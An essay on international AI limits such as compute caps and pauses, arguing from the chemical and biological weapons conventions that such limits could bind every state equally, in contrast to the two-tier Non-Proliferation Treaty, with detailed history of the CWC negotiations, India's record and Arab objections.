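# AI limits that bind every state equally, modeled on the chemical and biological weapons conventions

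## The objection to two-tier treaties and the reply that everyone can be bound alike

Researchers and campaigners have proposed two main kinds of international limit on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. A compute cap would forbid training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. A universal pause would halt work in every country on making the most capable AI more capable. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build such systems now, so either limit would bind most countries before they had built anything near it. Some of their officials fear an arrangement in which the leaders keep what they have and everyone else has to stop. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is already an arrangement of this kind.

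Defenders of limits can point to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Both forbid the same things to every party, including parties that held the weapons when they joined. AI limits that followed this pattern would not single out any state.

### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of what weapons it has.

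Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All other parties promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty requires no such checks of the five. The other parties cannot change these terms on their own, because an amendment needs a majority that includes all five. States on the agency's governing board have the same veto.

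In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with equipment and knowledge to share them. It also commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, yet more than half a century later the five still have their arsenals. A defender of the NPT would add that a country without the bomb also gains neighbours that have made the same promise, a benefit the five cannot take away. Most governments evidently thought the bargain worthwhile, since they joined, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

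India did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) is the best-known statement of its case. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, published the essay a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He asked why it would be dangerous for India to have nuclear weapons if having them made the five recognized nuclear powers safer. Singh would accept universal disarmament or equal security for all, but not a line that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". On this view, the treaty's 1995 extension made that line permanent.

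Singh was defending the tests and had every reason to present them as principled. But Bidwai (1998), in *India has shot itself in the head*, attacked the same tests as a disaster for the country and still credited India with "principled, universal, non-discriminatory grounds" for refusing the NPT in 1968. India had also called for a non-discriminatory non-proliferation treaty in 1965, before the NPT existed. It objected to the NPT's two classes of states, not to the idea of a limit.

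### Kicking away the ladder

Another complaint, often conflated with India's, comes from trade policy. The economist Friedrich List wrote in 1841 that anyone who has reached "the summit of greatness" kicks away the ladder he climbed (quoted in Prospect's *Free trade fallacy*). In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Ha-Joon Chang (2002) applied the image to today's rich countries. Britain shielded its industries heavily from 1721 until about 1860. The United States, by Chang's account, was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Both adopted free trade once they were economically dominant, and then pressed it on poorer countries.

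Free-market economists contest this history, as in *Ha Joon Chang*, a rebuttal published by the IEA, a London think tank. The kind of rule Chang attacked matters more here than the dispute over tariffs. Advocates of free trade recommend the same policies to every country, so it is not a two-tier arrangement. Chang objected to applying a single "global standard" to countries at very different stages of development, and wanted world trade rules rewritten so that developing countries could use tariffs and subsidies more freely. Unlike Singh, who wanted one rule for all, Chang thought such a rule could itself be unjust.

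Officials have begun to raise this objection about AI. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

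Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, probably had this statement in mind when he told the UN Security Council in September that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar warned that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. Dar was making the ladder-pulling charge almost word for word, though his government said it took the case for pacing seriously.

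Other governments came close to making this objection the same week. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected the speeches in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. At the Security Council, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister said developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, according to a Reuters story that Dunya News ran as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Most of these speakers wanted technology, money and a part in writing the rules. They were not responding to a particular proposal for a cap or a pause, so their speeches are better evidence of how such a proposal would be received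 than of settled opposition to one.

People who simply dislike regulation can also make this charge. The United States is home to most of the incumbents, but its vice president, J.D. Vance, told a Paris summit that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, quotes the remark.

In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing of Anthropic's call that June for leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Days earlier, the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing proves little about motive, but the paper's focus on it shows how a rival's researchers are likely to read a request for restraint from a company that is ahead.

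### The reply

India's record is the best evidence for the reply. India refused to join the NPT but was an original party to both the BWC and the CWC, and the CWC required it to give up chemical weapons it had. Speaking for India at the UN, Banerjee (2015), in *Statement by Mr. Abhishek Banerjee, Hon'ble Member of Parliament*, said that it had finished destroying them in 2009. He called the two conventions "examples of non-discriminatory treaties" and a possible model for eliminating nuclear weapons. Six years later, Rawat (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Pradeep Kumar Rawat*, praised the CWC in much the same terms before the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it.

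India may well have given up its chemical weapons partly because they mattered less to its security than nuclear ones. But it has also held up the chemical and biological weapons conventions for decades as what the NPT should have been, which is hard to reconcile with a dislike of limits as such.

The argument for AI is that a limit need not name any country or contain a cut-off date. It can forbid a kind of model, or training runs above a certain size, to the United States and Uganda alike. It can also require anyone already over the limit to come back within it.

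Countries without frontier companies have their own reasons to want such a rule. Dar told the Security Council that the risks of uncontrolled AI "would be borne by all", and a country with no say over the systems behind those risks is badly placed to protect itself. The Indian report *India's AI Gambit*, from NatStrat, raises the concern that terrorists could use AI models to make chemical and biological weapons. It argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leaders because it supplies many of their customers and much of their talent and data.

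The leaders also have a reason to want everyone bound. The campaign group PauseAI argues that no country or company will risk its competitive advantage by stopping for long while others carry on. A latecomer that wants to bind the leaders could therefore sign the same treaty as a leader that wants to bind its rivals. Existing proposals of this type include If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* and the compute cap in Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, which its proposer likens to an NPT turned upside down.

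All this is a good answer to Singh but a much weaker one to Chang, because free trade rules did not single out any countries either.

### Equal in form and equal in effect

Suppose a street has single-storey cottages and one five-storey block of flats, and the council bans buildings of more than two storeys. The rule is equal in form because it reads the same for every owner. If it covers only new building, the block stays up and no cottage owner can ever match it. If it also covers standing buildings, the block's owner has to remove three floors, the cottage owners lose only the chance to build high, and the same maximum applies to every building in the street. Even then, the block's owner still has the money from years of rent and may have a seat on the council.

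A rule is equal in effect when its consequences fall evenly, and the street suggests how to check. Any proposed ban has to face four questions, which the NPT illustrates:

1. Is the rule the same for everyone? Under the NPT it is not, and no further inquiry is necessary to see why India objected.
2. Is the sacrifice comparable? The five gave up the freedom to share their weapons. The others gave up ever having any, and let inspectors in. Comparisons here are awkward, because a country can lose a thing it has or a thing it might have had. In 1968 India had no bomb to surrender, yet Singh treated the loss of the option as a danger to the country.
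3. Where does each state end up? The NPT leaves five states with nuclear weapons and the rest without. But a ban could also demand far more of the leaders than of anyone else and still leave them in front, like the owner with the rent in the bank.
4. Who decides? Somebody has to inspect, interpret and amend. The NPT's five can each block any change to it.

A treaty may do well on one of these and badly on another, and governments care about different ones. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", which concerns who decides. Jaishankar's claim that each nation has a right to develop its own models is about where each state ends up. A cap that every government had helped to write could satisfy Mottley and still offend Jaishankar if it were low enough.

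India praised the chemical ban, but Banerjee asked for the CWC to operate without hindering legitimate activity, "especially in countries like India with a large and growing chemical industry". Civilian uses matter even more with AI. Shettima told the UN that the technology can be used to wage war, but can also improve healthcare, farming and schools. A limit on AI might therefore take away both a military tool and an economic one.

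### What an AI limit could take hold of

AI offers a treaty several different things to forbid, and a ban on one can leave the others alone.

Companies make AI models by training them. Software processes enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to improve it at the tasks its makers have set. The largest training runs take months and use entire data centres.

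Training an AI model produces a computer file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike burning a tonne of nerve agent, deleting a set of weights may not get rid of it, because the state may have kept another copy.

Inference means running a trained model. Every chatbot answer is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes when it writes software or searches the web. A cap on training alone would not limit inference, so countries that already had powerful models could keep using them.

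A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of the run, and a compute cap would limit that total. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of these steps at once. Analysts usually measure a country's or a company's computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take a single chip about 3,200 years, a country with 1,000 chips a little over three years, and a company with 100,000 chips under twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

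## How the chemical and biological bans came to bind possessors

The CWC is the best precedent for an AI limit that binds everyone, because the countries with the largest stocks of chemical weapons joined it and destroyed those stocks. The treaty nearly split its parties into two classes, much as the NPT does, because from September 1989 until May 1991 the United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons after the ban took effect.

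### What the chemical ban requires

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of poison gas in war. But Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a UN guide to the negotiations, points out that it left countries free to develop, make and store the gas. Each party to the CWC promises, in Article I of the official text (OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*), "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anybody else do so. A country attacked with gas therefore may not retaliate with gas.

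Article I also obliges each party to destroy the chemical weapons it has, any it left behind in another country, and the plants that made them. Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on what it is for. Parties may use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against gas attack, as long as the types and amounts fit those purposes. A country can therefore have a large chemical industry without having chemical weapons.

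Under Article III of the CWC, a new party has 30 days to declare what it has. A possessor must give the exact location and quantity of its stocks, with a detailed inventory and a general plan for destroying them. It must also report any plant, open or closed, that has made chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. That date only determines how far back each country has to search its records, whereas the NPT's cut-off date sorts countries into two classes.

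Many countries declared production plants even though they no longer had any weapons. Patel (2015), in *The state practice of India and the development of international law*, lists twelve parties that had declared 64 production plants between them. The twelve include all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT.

The treaty's one exemption for past actions lets a party leave out weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. Any party may use the exemption, but it is relevant only to countries with old arsenals.

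Article IV sets the timetable for destroying stocks. Inspectors get access as soon as the possessor submits its declaration, and from then on it may move its weapons only to a destruction plant. It must start destroying them within two years of joining. All original parties had to finish by 29 April 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect. A possessor that joins after that date must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order that the OPCW's Executive Council sets.

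Article V covers weapons factories because a country that destroyed its stocks but kept its factories could soon make more. Weapons work must stop at once, and each plant must close within 90 days. Destruction of the plant must begin within a year and finish by the same ten-year deadline. A party can ask to convert a plant to peaceful production, but only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", and the parties decide together whether to allow it.

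Nearly all of this work falls on possessors. A country that never had chemical weapons declares this and has no further obligations under Articles IV and V, although inspectors may still visit its chemical industry. *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that poorer countries were objecting in May 1991 to the idea of helping to fund the monitoring of American and Soviet stocks. The treaty largely met their objection. Under Article IV, a possessor pays to destroy its weapons and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, also pays for the inspectors who monitor the destruction.

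The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires the most from the countries that had the most chemical weapons, because they must destroy their stockpiles. A country that came late to the technology could hardly complain that the treaty let earlier possessors keep an advantage it denied to others.

### The 2% reserve

In his *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, Bush (1989) offered to destroy 98% of US chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty, provided that the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the last 2% within ten years, but only "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons" had signed. It would also immediately begin cutting its stocks by more than 80% if the Soviets came down to the same level.

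This offer was large in tonnage. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%* noted that the Soviets would have to make the deeper cut because they probably had the bigger arsenal. In 1987 they had put their stocks at no more than 50,000 tons, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology.

*Chemical Charades*, an October 1989 column in the Christian Science Monitor, reported sceptics' complaints that Congress had already ordered the 80% cut, and that the cut would mostly remove bulky, outmoded weapons with little military use.

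The main problem was the last 2%. Bush told the General Assembly that more than 20 countries either had chemical weapons or could make them. Any one of them could block the destruction of the American reserve by refusing to sign. Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, raised this objection within days, according to the same column. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze urged the two powers to commit to more before there was a treaty.

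The White House set the condition because it worried about Libya, Syria and Iraq, and did not want to be without chemical weapons while one of them might still have some. But a small country bordering Iraq had more reason to worry than the United States did, and it would have had no reserve. The condition would have given the United States an exemption from a ban that was total for non-possessors.

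The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989), drafted six weeks after the speech, gives an idea of what the exemption was for. The reserve would be 500 tons of chemical agent. It had to be enough to deter an enemy from using gas and to retaliate if deterrence failed, and it would preserve American expertise and factories. One version consisted of about 38,000 artillery shells, 2,400 rockets and 2,500 bombs.

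Many of these weapons did not exist yet. The department planned to replace its old stock with "binary" weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until they combine into nerve agent, and estimated the remaining cost at about $2.7 billion. The government was therefore offering to scrap 98% of its chemical weapons while planning to buy new ones, some of which would make up the other 2%.

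The Soviet Union changed its position, and on 1 June 1990 it and the United States agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their declared stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, according to White House fact sheets (1990). Once a global treaty was in force, each would cut its stocks to 500 tons by the treaty's eighth year. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined for all members to destroy their remaining stocks over the following two years.

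"Enough countries" was a less strict test than "all nations capable", but it still left the two largest possessors with weapons and a reason to keep them. Five hundred tons was 2% of the American arsenal at the time, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 90/06/12* (1990) records that Moscow sent the agreement to Geneva, where some forty countries were negotiating the treaty.

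The draft chemical weapons convention gave every party ten years to destroy all its chemical weapons, and even American allies told Washington that they opposed an exception. By May 1991, The Christian Science Monitor reported, the Bush administration was admitting that its position had been extremely unpopular with the delegates and that only the Soviets had endorsed it.

Developing countries had been uneasy before the reserve came up. Kamal (1989), Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that many of them felt the talks did not fully reflect their concerns. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush Challenges USSR on Chemical Arms* (1989) reported that some were reluctant to give up chemical weapons unless the stronger powers cut their nuclear ones. James Baker, the US secretary of state, thought that after Bush's offer nobody could say the major powers had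 chemical weapons and were "just dragging their feet", but people could still make that criticism with 500 tons in reserve.

On 13 May 1991 the president gave way. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also gave up the right to use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, once the treaty took effect. He still wanted to put pressure on countries that stayed outside the treaty, but now by having parties refuse to trade with them in materials related to chemical weapons.

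Negotiators in Geneva finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 7 August 1992, and Press Secretary Fitzwater promised that the United States would sign as soon as it could (*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1992).

If Bush had kept to his original condition, the reserve might well exist today. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the treaty, though Israel has signed it. Most analysts believe North Korea has a large stock of chemical weapons. A single unfriendly government could have prolonged the exemption, which looked temporary in 1989, for as long as it refused to join. An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep their best models until every capable country had joined would run the same risk.

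### Sixteen years late

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons under the CWC: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. They destroyed a total of 72,304 tonnes under inspection, according to OPCW (2023). Albania had about 17 tonnes. According to Rozei's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (2023), Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so these two countries held more than nine-tenths of the total.

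None of the possessors met the deadline of April 2007. The treaty allows extensions of up to five years, and several countries finished within theirs. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, did not. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with nerve agent, at Blue Grass in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original deadline.

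A lack of money slowed Russia's destruction of its chemical weapons. An American official complained as early as 1991 that Moscow was slow to fund the work, and in December 2000 The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2000) warned that Russia's difficulties could eventually undermine the treaty's credibility. In the United States, much of the delay came from disagreement over how to destroy the weapons. People living near Blue Grass did not want the army to burn nerve agent nearby. Craig Williams, who led a citizens' commission there, told Rozei that the hardest part was persuading the military to give up incineration and neutralise the weapons chemically.

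American officials worried that Iran, Syria and Russia would call the delays hypocritical. Libya's case is some evidence that a weaker country could also run late without being punished. Libya had very little to destroy and also missed the final extended deadline of April 2012. The other parties treated it much as they treated Russia and the United States, letting all three continue under closer reporting. The leniency was at least even-handed, though it benefited the countries with tens of thousands of tonnes to destroy far more.

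The 72,304 tonnes include only what governments declared, and some probably did not declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, yet OPCW investigators found that it used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018. Many governments accuse Russia of poisoning its opponents with nerve agents. If they are right, Russia either kept some back or has made more. Even with inspectors, a ban can leave a state that cheats better armed than neighbours that comply.

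### India's undeclared weapons

India's record on chemical weapons is a bit more awkward than its diplomats suggest when they present the country as a model party to the CWC. In 1989 India told the UN secretary-general that it had no chemical weapons, as Patel recounts, and in August 1992 it said so again in a joint declaration with Pakistan. It signed the treaty on 14 January 1993, a day after signing opened, and ratified it in September 1996. In 1997 it declared a stockpile and the plants that had made it.

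Patel infers that India may have produced the weapons after the declaration with Pakistan. He also reports a belief that the programme dated from the Cold War, which would mean the earlier denials were false. Either way, India disclosed under the treaty what it had twice publicly denied. It temporarily converted the production plants to destroy the weapons, and by March 2009 it had destroyed its entire stockpile of roughly 1,000 tonnes.

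This makes India's case more useful to anyone who wants an equal AI treaty. Nobody could prove that India had chemical weapons, but it still joined a treaty that required it to declare them, let inspectors in and destroy them all, on the same terms as the United States.

Patel mainly argues that India's conduct on weapons of mass destruction reflects the power and interests of a dominant state. India's stated principles may still be sincere, since a country can follow both its principles and its interests when the two agree.

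The Chemical Weapons Convention's equal wording settled India's objection to the rule, but after joining, India still worried that officials would apply it in a discriminatory way. In November 2025, its ambassador to the OPCW, Kumar Tuhin, called for "non-discriminatory implementation" of the treaty (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kumar Tuhin*, 2025). He added that inspections of civilian industry should not hold back the parties' economic and technological progress.

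### The biological ban, which nobody checks

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, two decades before they agreed to ban chemical ones. The biological ban was easier because soldiers did not much want the weapons. According to Bernauer, the military thought the effect of germs on a battlefield would be unpredictable, whereas armies had repeatedly used gas. Germs are still "easy to create, but hard to use" (Lewis, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026), and they may well infect the side that releases them.

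The BWC forbids every party to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and gave those that had them nine months to destroy them or turn them to peaceful use. Its rules treat parties as equally as the CWC's do, but it has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW to send them. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, each have a veto.

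The Soviet Union, one of the five, took full advantage. It had helped to write the BWC, but at about the time the convention came into force, it was setting up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat to develop biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

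The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its own before the BWC took effect. So for more than fifteen years, the United States had no biological arsenal and the Soviet Union had the largest in history, even though the treaty imposed the same duties on both.

The lack of inspections also harms honest parties, because they cannot show that they comply. Patel finds no clear evidence that India ever had an offensive biological programme, but says it is difficult to be sure without verification.

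Verifying a biological ban is hard even for governments that want to do it, because much of the equipment is also used in ordinary industry. Lewis recalls that officials once considered restrictions on breweries. Talks about adding inspections went on through the 1990s but usually took second place to more pressing business, such as the CWC and the extension of the NPT. The journal that published Kisselev's *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested thinking of the talks as "the orphan negotiations".

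By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol that would have required parties to declare relevant sites and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and other governments were furious that the United States had pulled out at the last minute.

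In 2022 the parties to the BWC set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The treaty still has no inspectorate, more than fifty years after it came into force.

### The nuclear ban, which no possessor joined

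A treaty with equal terms now covers nuclear weapons as well. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. It bans every party from developing, testing, making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed country can disarm first and then join, or join first and destroy its weapons by an agreed deadline.

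More than 70 countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of the nine that have nuclear weapons has, so it requires them to give up nothing. Almost all of the parties had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required them to give up little more.

On paper, this treaty is what Jaswant Singh wanted in 1998, because it makes no distinction between states that have nuclear weapons and states that don't. India stayed away from the negotiations and announced in 2017 that it would not join. It said that it still supported a universal ban with proper verification, but that the ban should be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference works by consensus, so any nuclear power can block negotiations from starting.

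The complaint about verification has some merit, as the Soviet biological programme shows. But India had by then been openly nuclear-armed for almost two decades, and it turned down an equal rule that would have required it to give up a weapon it valued. Its praise for the CWC is good evidence that equal treatment makes a ban easier to accept, but poor evidence that equal treatment is enough.

### Why the possessors gave up gas

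The nuclear ban is as equal as the chemical one, so equality alone cannot explain why the big possessors joined only one of them.

Many people in 1991 saw Bush's reversal as a sign that chemical weapons were no longer much use, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The Gulf War had just suggested that conventional firepower could deal with the threat of gas, even against Iraq, which had used it before. Congress had also told the army to destroy its old stocks by 1999 whatever happened in Geneva, so much of what the United States gave up was already due to be destroyed.

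But American commanders had still seen a use for gas before the war. The U.S. Department of Defense draft of 1989 shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 8,238 tons of it. The heads of the unified commands, which direct American forces around the world, considered a new nerve-gas bomb, the Bigeye, the key binary weapon for deterring chemical attack. Congress twice refused to fund the bomb's production. By 1991 Washington had become more confident that it could manage without gas, though the gas was no less deadly.

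Some of that confidence came from nuclear weapons. In 1996, when the Senate was considering the CWC, Defense Secretary William Perry said that anyone who attacked the United States with chemical weapons would have to fear a response with any weapon in the American arsenal, and he would not rule out a nuclear one. Russia had the same fallback. Nearly all the chemical weapons destroyed under the CWC, by weight, belonged to nuclear powers.

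States with chemical weapons but no nuclear weapons had a harder choice. The Christian Science Monitor's 1989 column argued that a ban on chemical weapons alone amounted to asking Libya, Syria and Iraq to disarm while Israel kept its nuclear weapons, and several Arab governments later refused to sign the CWC on much the same grounds. Some of these states did give up their stocks, but South Korea had American protection, and Albania and Libya had very little to lose. Syria joined when the United States was threatening to bomb it, and evidently did not give up everything.

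The end of the Cold War only partly explains why the chemical ban came to bind possessors. In February 1990 Peru's ambassador in Geneva was already counting American and Soviet cuts in chemical weapons among the signs that the Cold War was over, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Thirty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1990) shows. The thaw made those cuts possible. But according to The Trench (2018), it also made the global talks less urgent, because the two sides no longer feared each other's arsenals so much, and it was the Gulf War that brought the talks to a conclusion. The thaw also produced the 2% reserve, because the superpowers agreed to shrink their arsenals but were content to keep some weapons.

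The best explanation for the final treaty's equal terms is that the United States wanted other countries to sign it. In 1989 Bush argued for a ban by pointing to the spread of chemical weapons into regional conflicts, and in 1991 he pointed to "unscrupulous regimes" that would threaten civilians with them. Other delegations would not accept a total ban for themselves while the superpowers kept a reserve. When Bush dropped the reserve, he said he hoped this would spur other nations "to commit themselves equally". By then, giving up the last 500 tons had come to seem a small concession in return for other countries' promises.

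The same motive could support an AI limit. The United States and China would each like to restrain the other, and both have reason to fear what smaller groups might do with powerful models. But neither regards frontier AI as a weapon it could do without. The companies that build it are among the most valuable in the world, and neither country has anything more powerful to fall back on, whereas the nuclear powers still had nuclear weapons when they gave up gas.

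Relations between the major powers have not thawed either. Lewis argues that an agreement on AI needs a shared sense of danger, which the superpowers had after the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States. He also recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. A compute cap is also a threshold, and each side would have good reason to push for a number that mainly covers the other's models.

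## Where equal weapons bans had unequal effects

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rule for every party and placed the heaviest burden on the states with the largest stockpiles, yet many Arab governments thought it would leave them worse off relative to Israel. They objected to the ban's effect more than its wording, because it does not restrict nuclear weapons, which Israel almost certainly has but has never officially acknowledged.

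### Gas and the bomb

In January 1989, representatives of 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol and speed up talks on a full chemical weapons ban. Iraq had recently used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue* reported that most of the Arab states there insisted nobody should ask them to give up chemical weapons unless Israel signed the NPT. Egypt's foreign minister, Esmat Abdel-Maguid, said that "any progress" on chemical weapons depended on a parallel ban on nuclear arms, according to the day-by-day record accompanying Kamal's essay.

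They argued, roughly, that a chemical weapons ban would bind both sides equally but weaken Israel's Arab neighbours more. Israel has nuclear weapons. Its Arab neighbours have none, and most of them had promised under the NPT never to get any. The only weapon of mass destruction they could threaten to use in return was gas, which is cheap and which many ordinary chemical plants can make. A ban would take away this deterrent, the only one they had. Israel would also have to give up any gas it had, but it would keep its nuclear weapons.

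Zanders (2012) argues in *Biological and Chemical Weapons and the Prospective Disarmament Process* that governments agree to give up weapons when their rivals' weapons do much the same job, a condition he calls functional equivalence. American and Soviet long-range missiles met this condition. If one side built more, so did the other, and neither became safer, so both could cut back without losing anything. When Zanders was writing, Israel's nuclear weapons and Syria's chemical weapons also did the same job, as a last resort if the country's survival was at stake. But a treaty that banned only one kind of weapon would have disarmed only one of the two countries.

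Gas may never have been much of a deterrent. Even MERIP's *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989), an essay very hostile to American policy, said that chemical weapons were "by no means a 'deterrent' in a class with nuclear weapons". They mostly kill or panic troops without protection, and Israel's army had good protection. If so, the Arab states were giving up less than they claimed, but the ban would still have left them at a nuclear disadvantage.

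The United States replied that chemical and nuclear weapons were unrelated, and that linking them would delay a chemical ban indefinitely. The first claim was weak, since its own defence secretary linked the two fairly directly seven years later, when he would not rule out a nuclear response to a gas attack. The second claim has held up much better, because Israel is still outside the NPT and a chemical ban that depended on its signature would still be on hold.

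Viktor Karpov, who objected later that year to the 2% reserve, told reporters in Paris that the Soviet Union would not support the Arab demand either. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so neither faced the loss that the Arab states were describing.

The conference ended with a declaration that everyone could sign. Its text, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (1989), promised a convention on "a non-discriminatory basis" and closed with a paragraph about general and complete disarmament, but did not mention nuclear weapons. The next day the Arab League's council still welcomed the closing paragraph as recognition that the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons belonged together.

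It is hard to tell how many of these governments meant to keep a chemical option. MERIP thought that most Arab and Third World speakers raised nuclear weapons as a reminder to the nuclear powers and did not want to block the ban, and that they were more bothered by the division of the world into responsible industrial states and everyone else. Kamal shared that worry, writing that the developing countries' greatest fear was a treaty that created "two classes of states". But diplomats told a New York Times reporter afterwards that the conference might have made Arab governments more aware of gas's value as a deterrent, and both accounts could be true of different countries.

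### Who signed, and who still has not

By the time the Chemical Weapons Convention was ready, some Arab writers and their sympathisers had concluded that the Middle East would still divide into states with advanced unconventional weapons and states without them. A 1992 article in MERIP argued that these two tiers were emerging and that the Arab states were likely to end up in the lower one, with the convention close to signature and supplier countries restricting missile technology.

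The Arab League met in Cairo on the eve of the signing ceremony in January 1993. Bellamy (1993), in *Arabs hold back on chemical arms ban*, reported that observers had expected none of its members to sign. Abdel-Maguid, by then the League's secretary-general, announced that several would. Most stayed away in protest at Israel's refusal to join the NPT, but Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia were among the first to sign, according to The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons*.

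Israel also signed. In *Address by Foreign Minister Peres at the Signing Ceremony*, Peres (1993) suggested that the region could become a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles, with its states checking on one another. This was much more than Israel's critics expected, though he set no date.

Arab states did not stay united in refusing to join the CWC, and by the middle of 2002 thirteen Arab League members had joined (Mills 2002, *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism*). The Gulf states were some distance from the conflict with Israel and cared about trade, which the treaty restricts by forbidding its parties to sell certain chemicals to countries outside it. Jordan had never tried to make chemical weapons, but some of its neighbours had, and the treaty offers help to any party that comes under chemical attack. Libya joined in 2004, Lebanon in 2008, Iraq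 in 2009 and Syria in 2013. Egypt is now the only League member outside the treaty.

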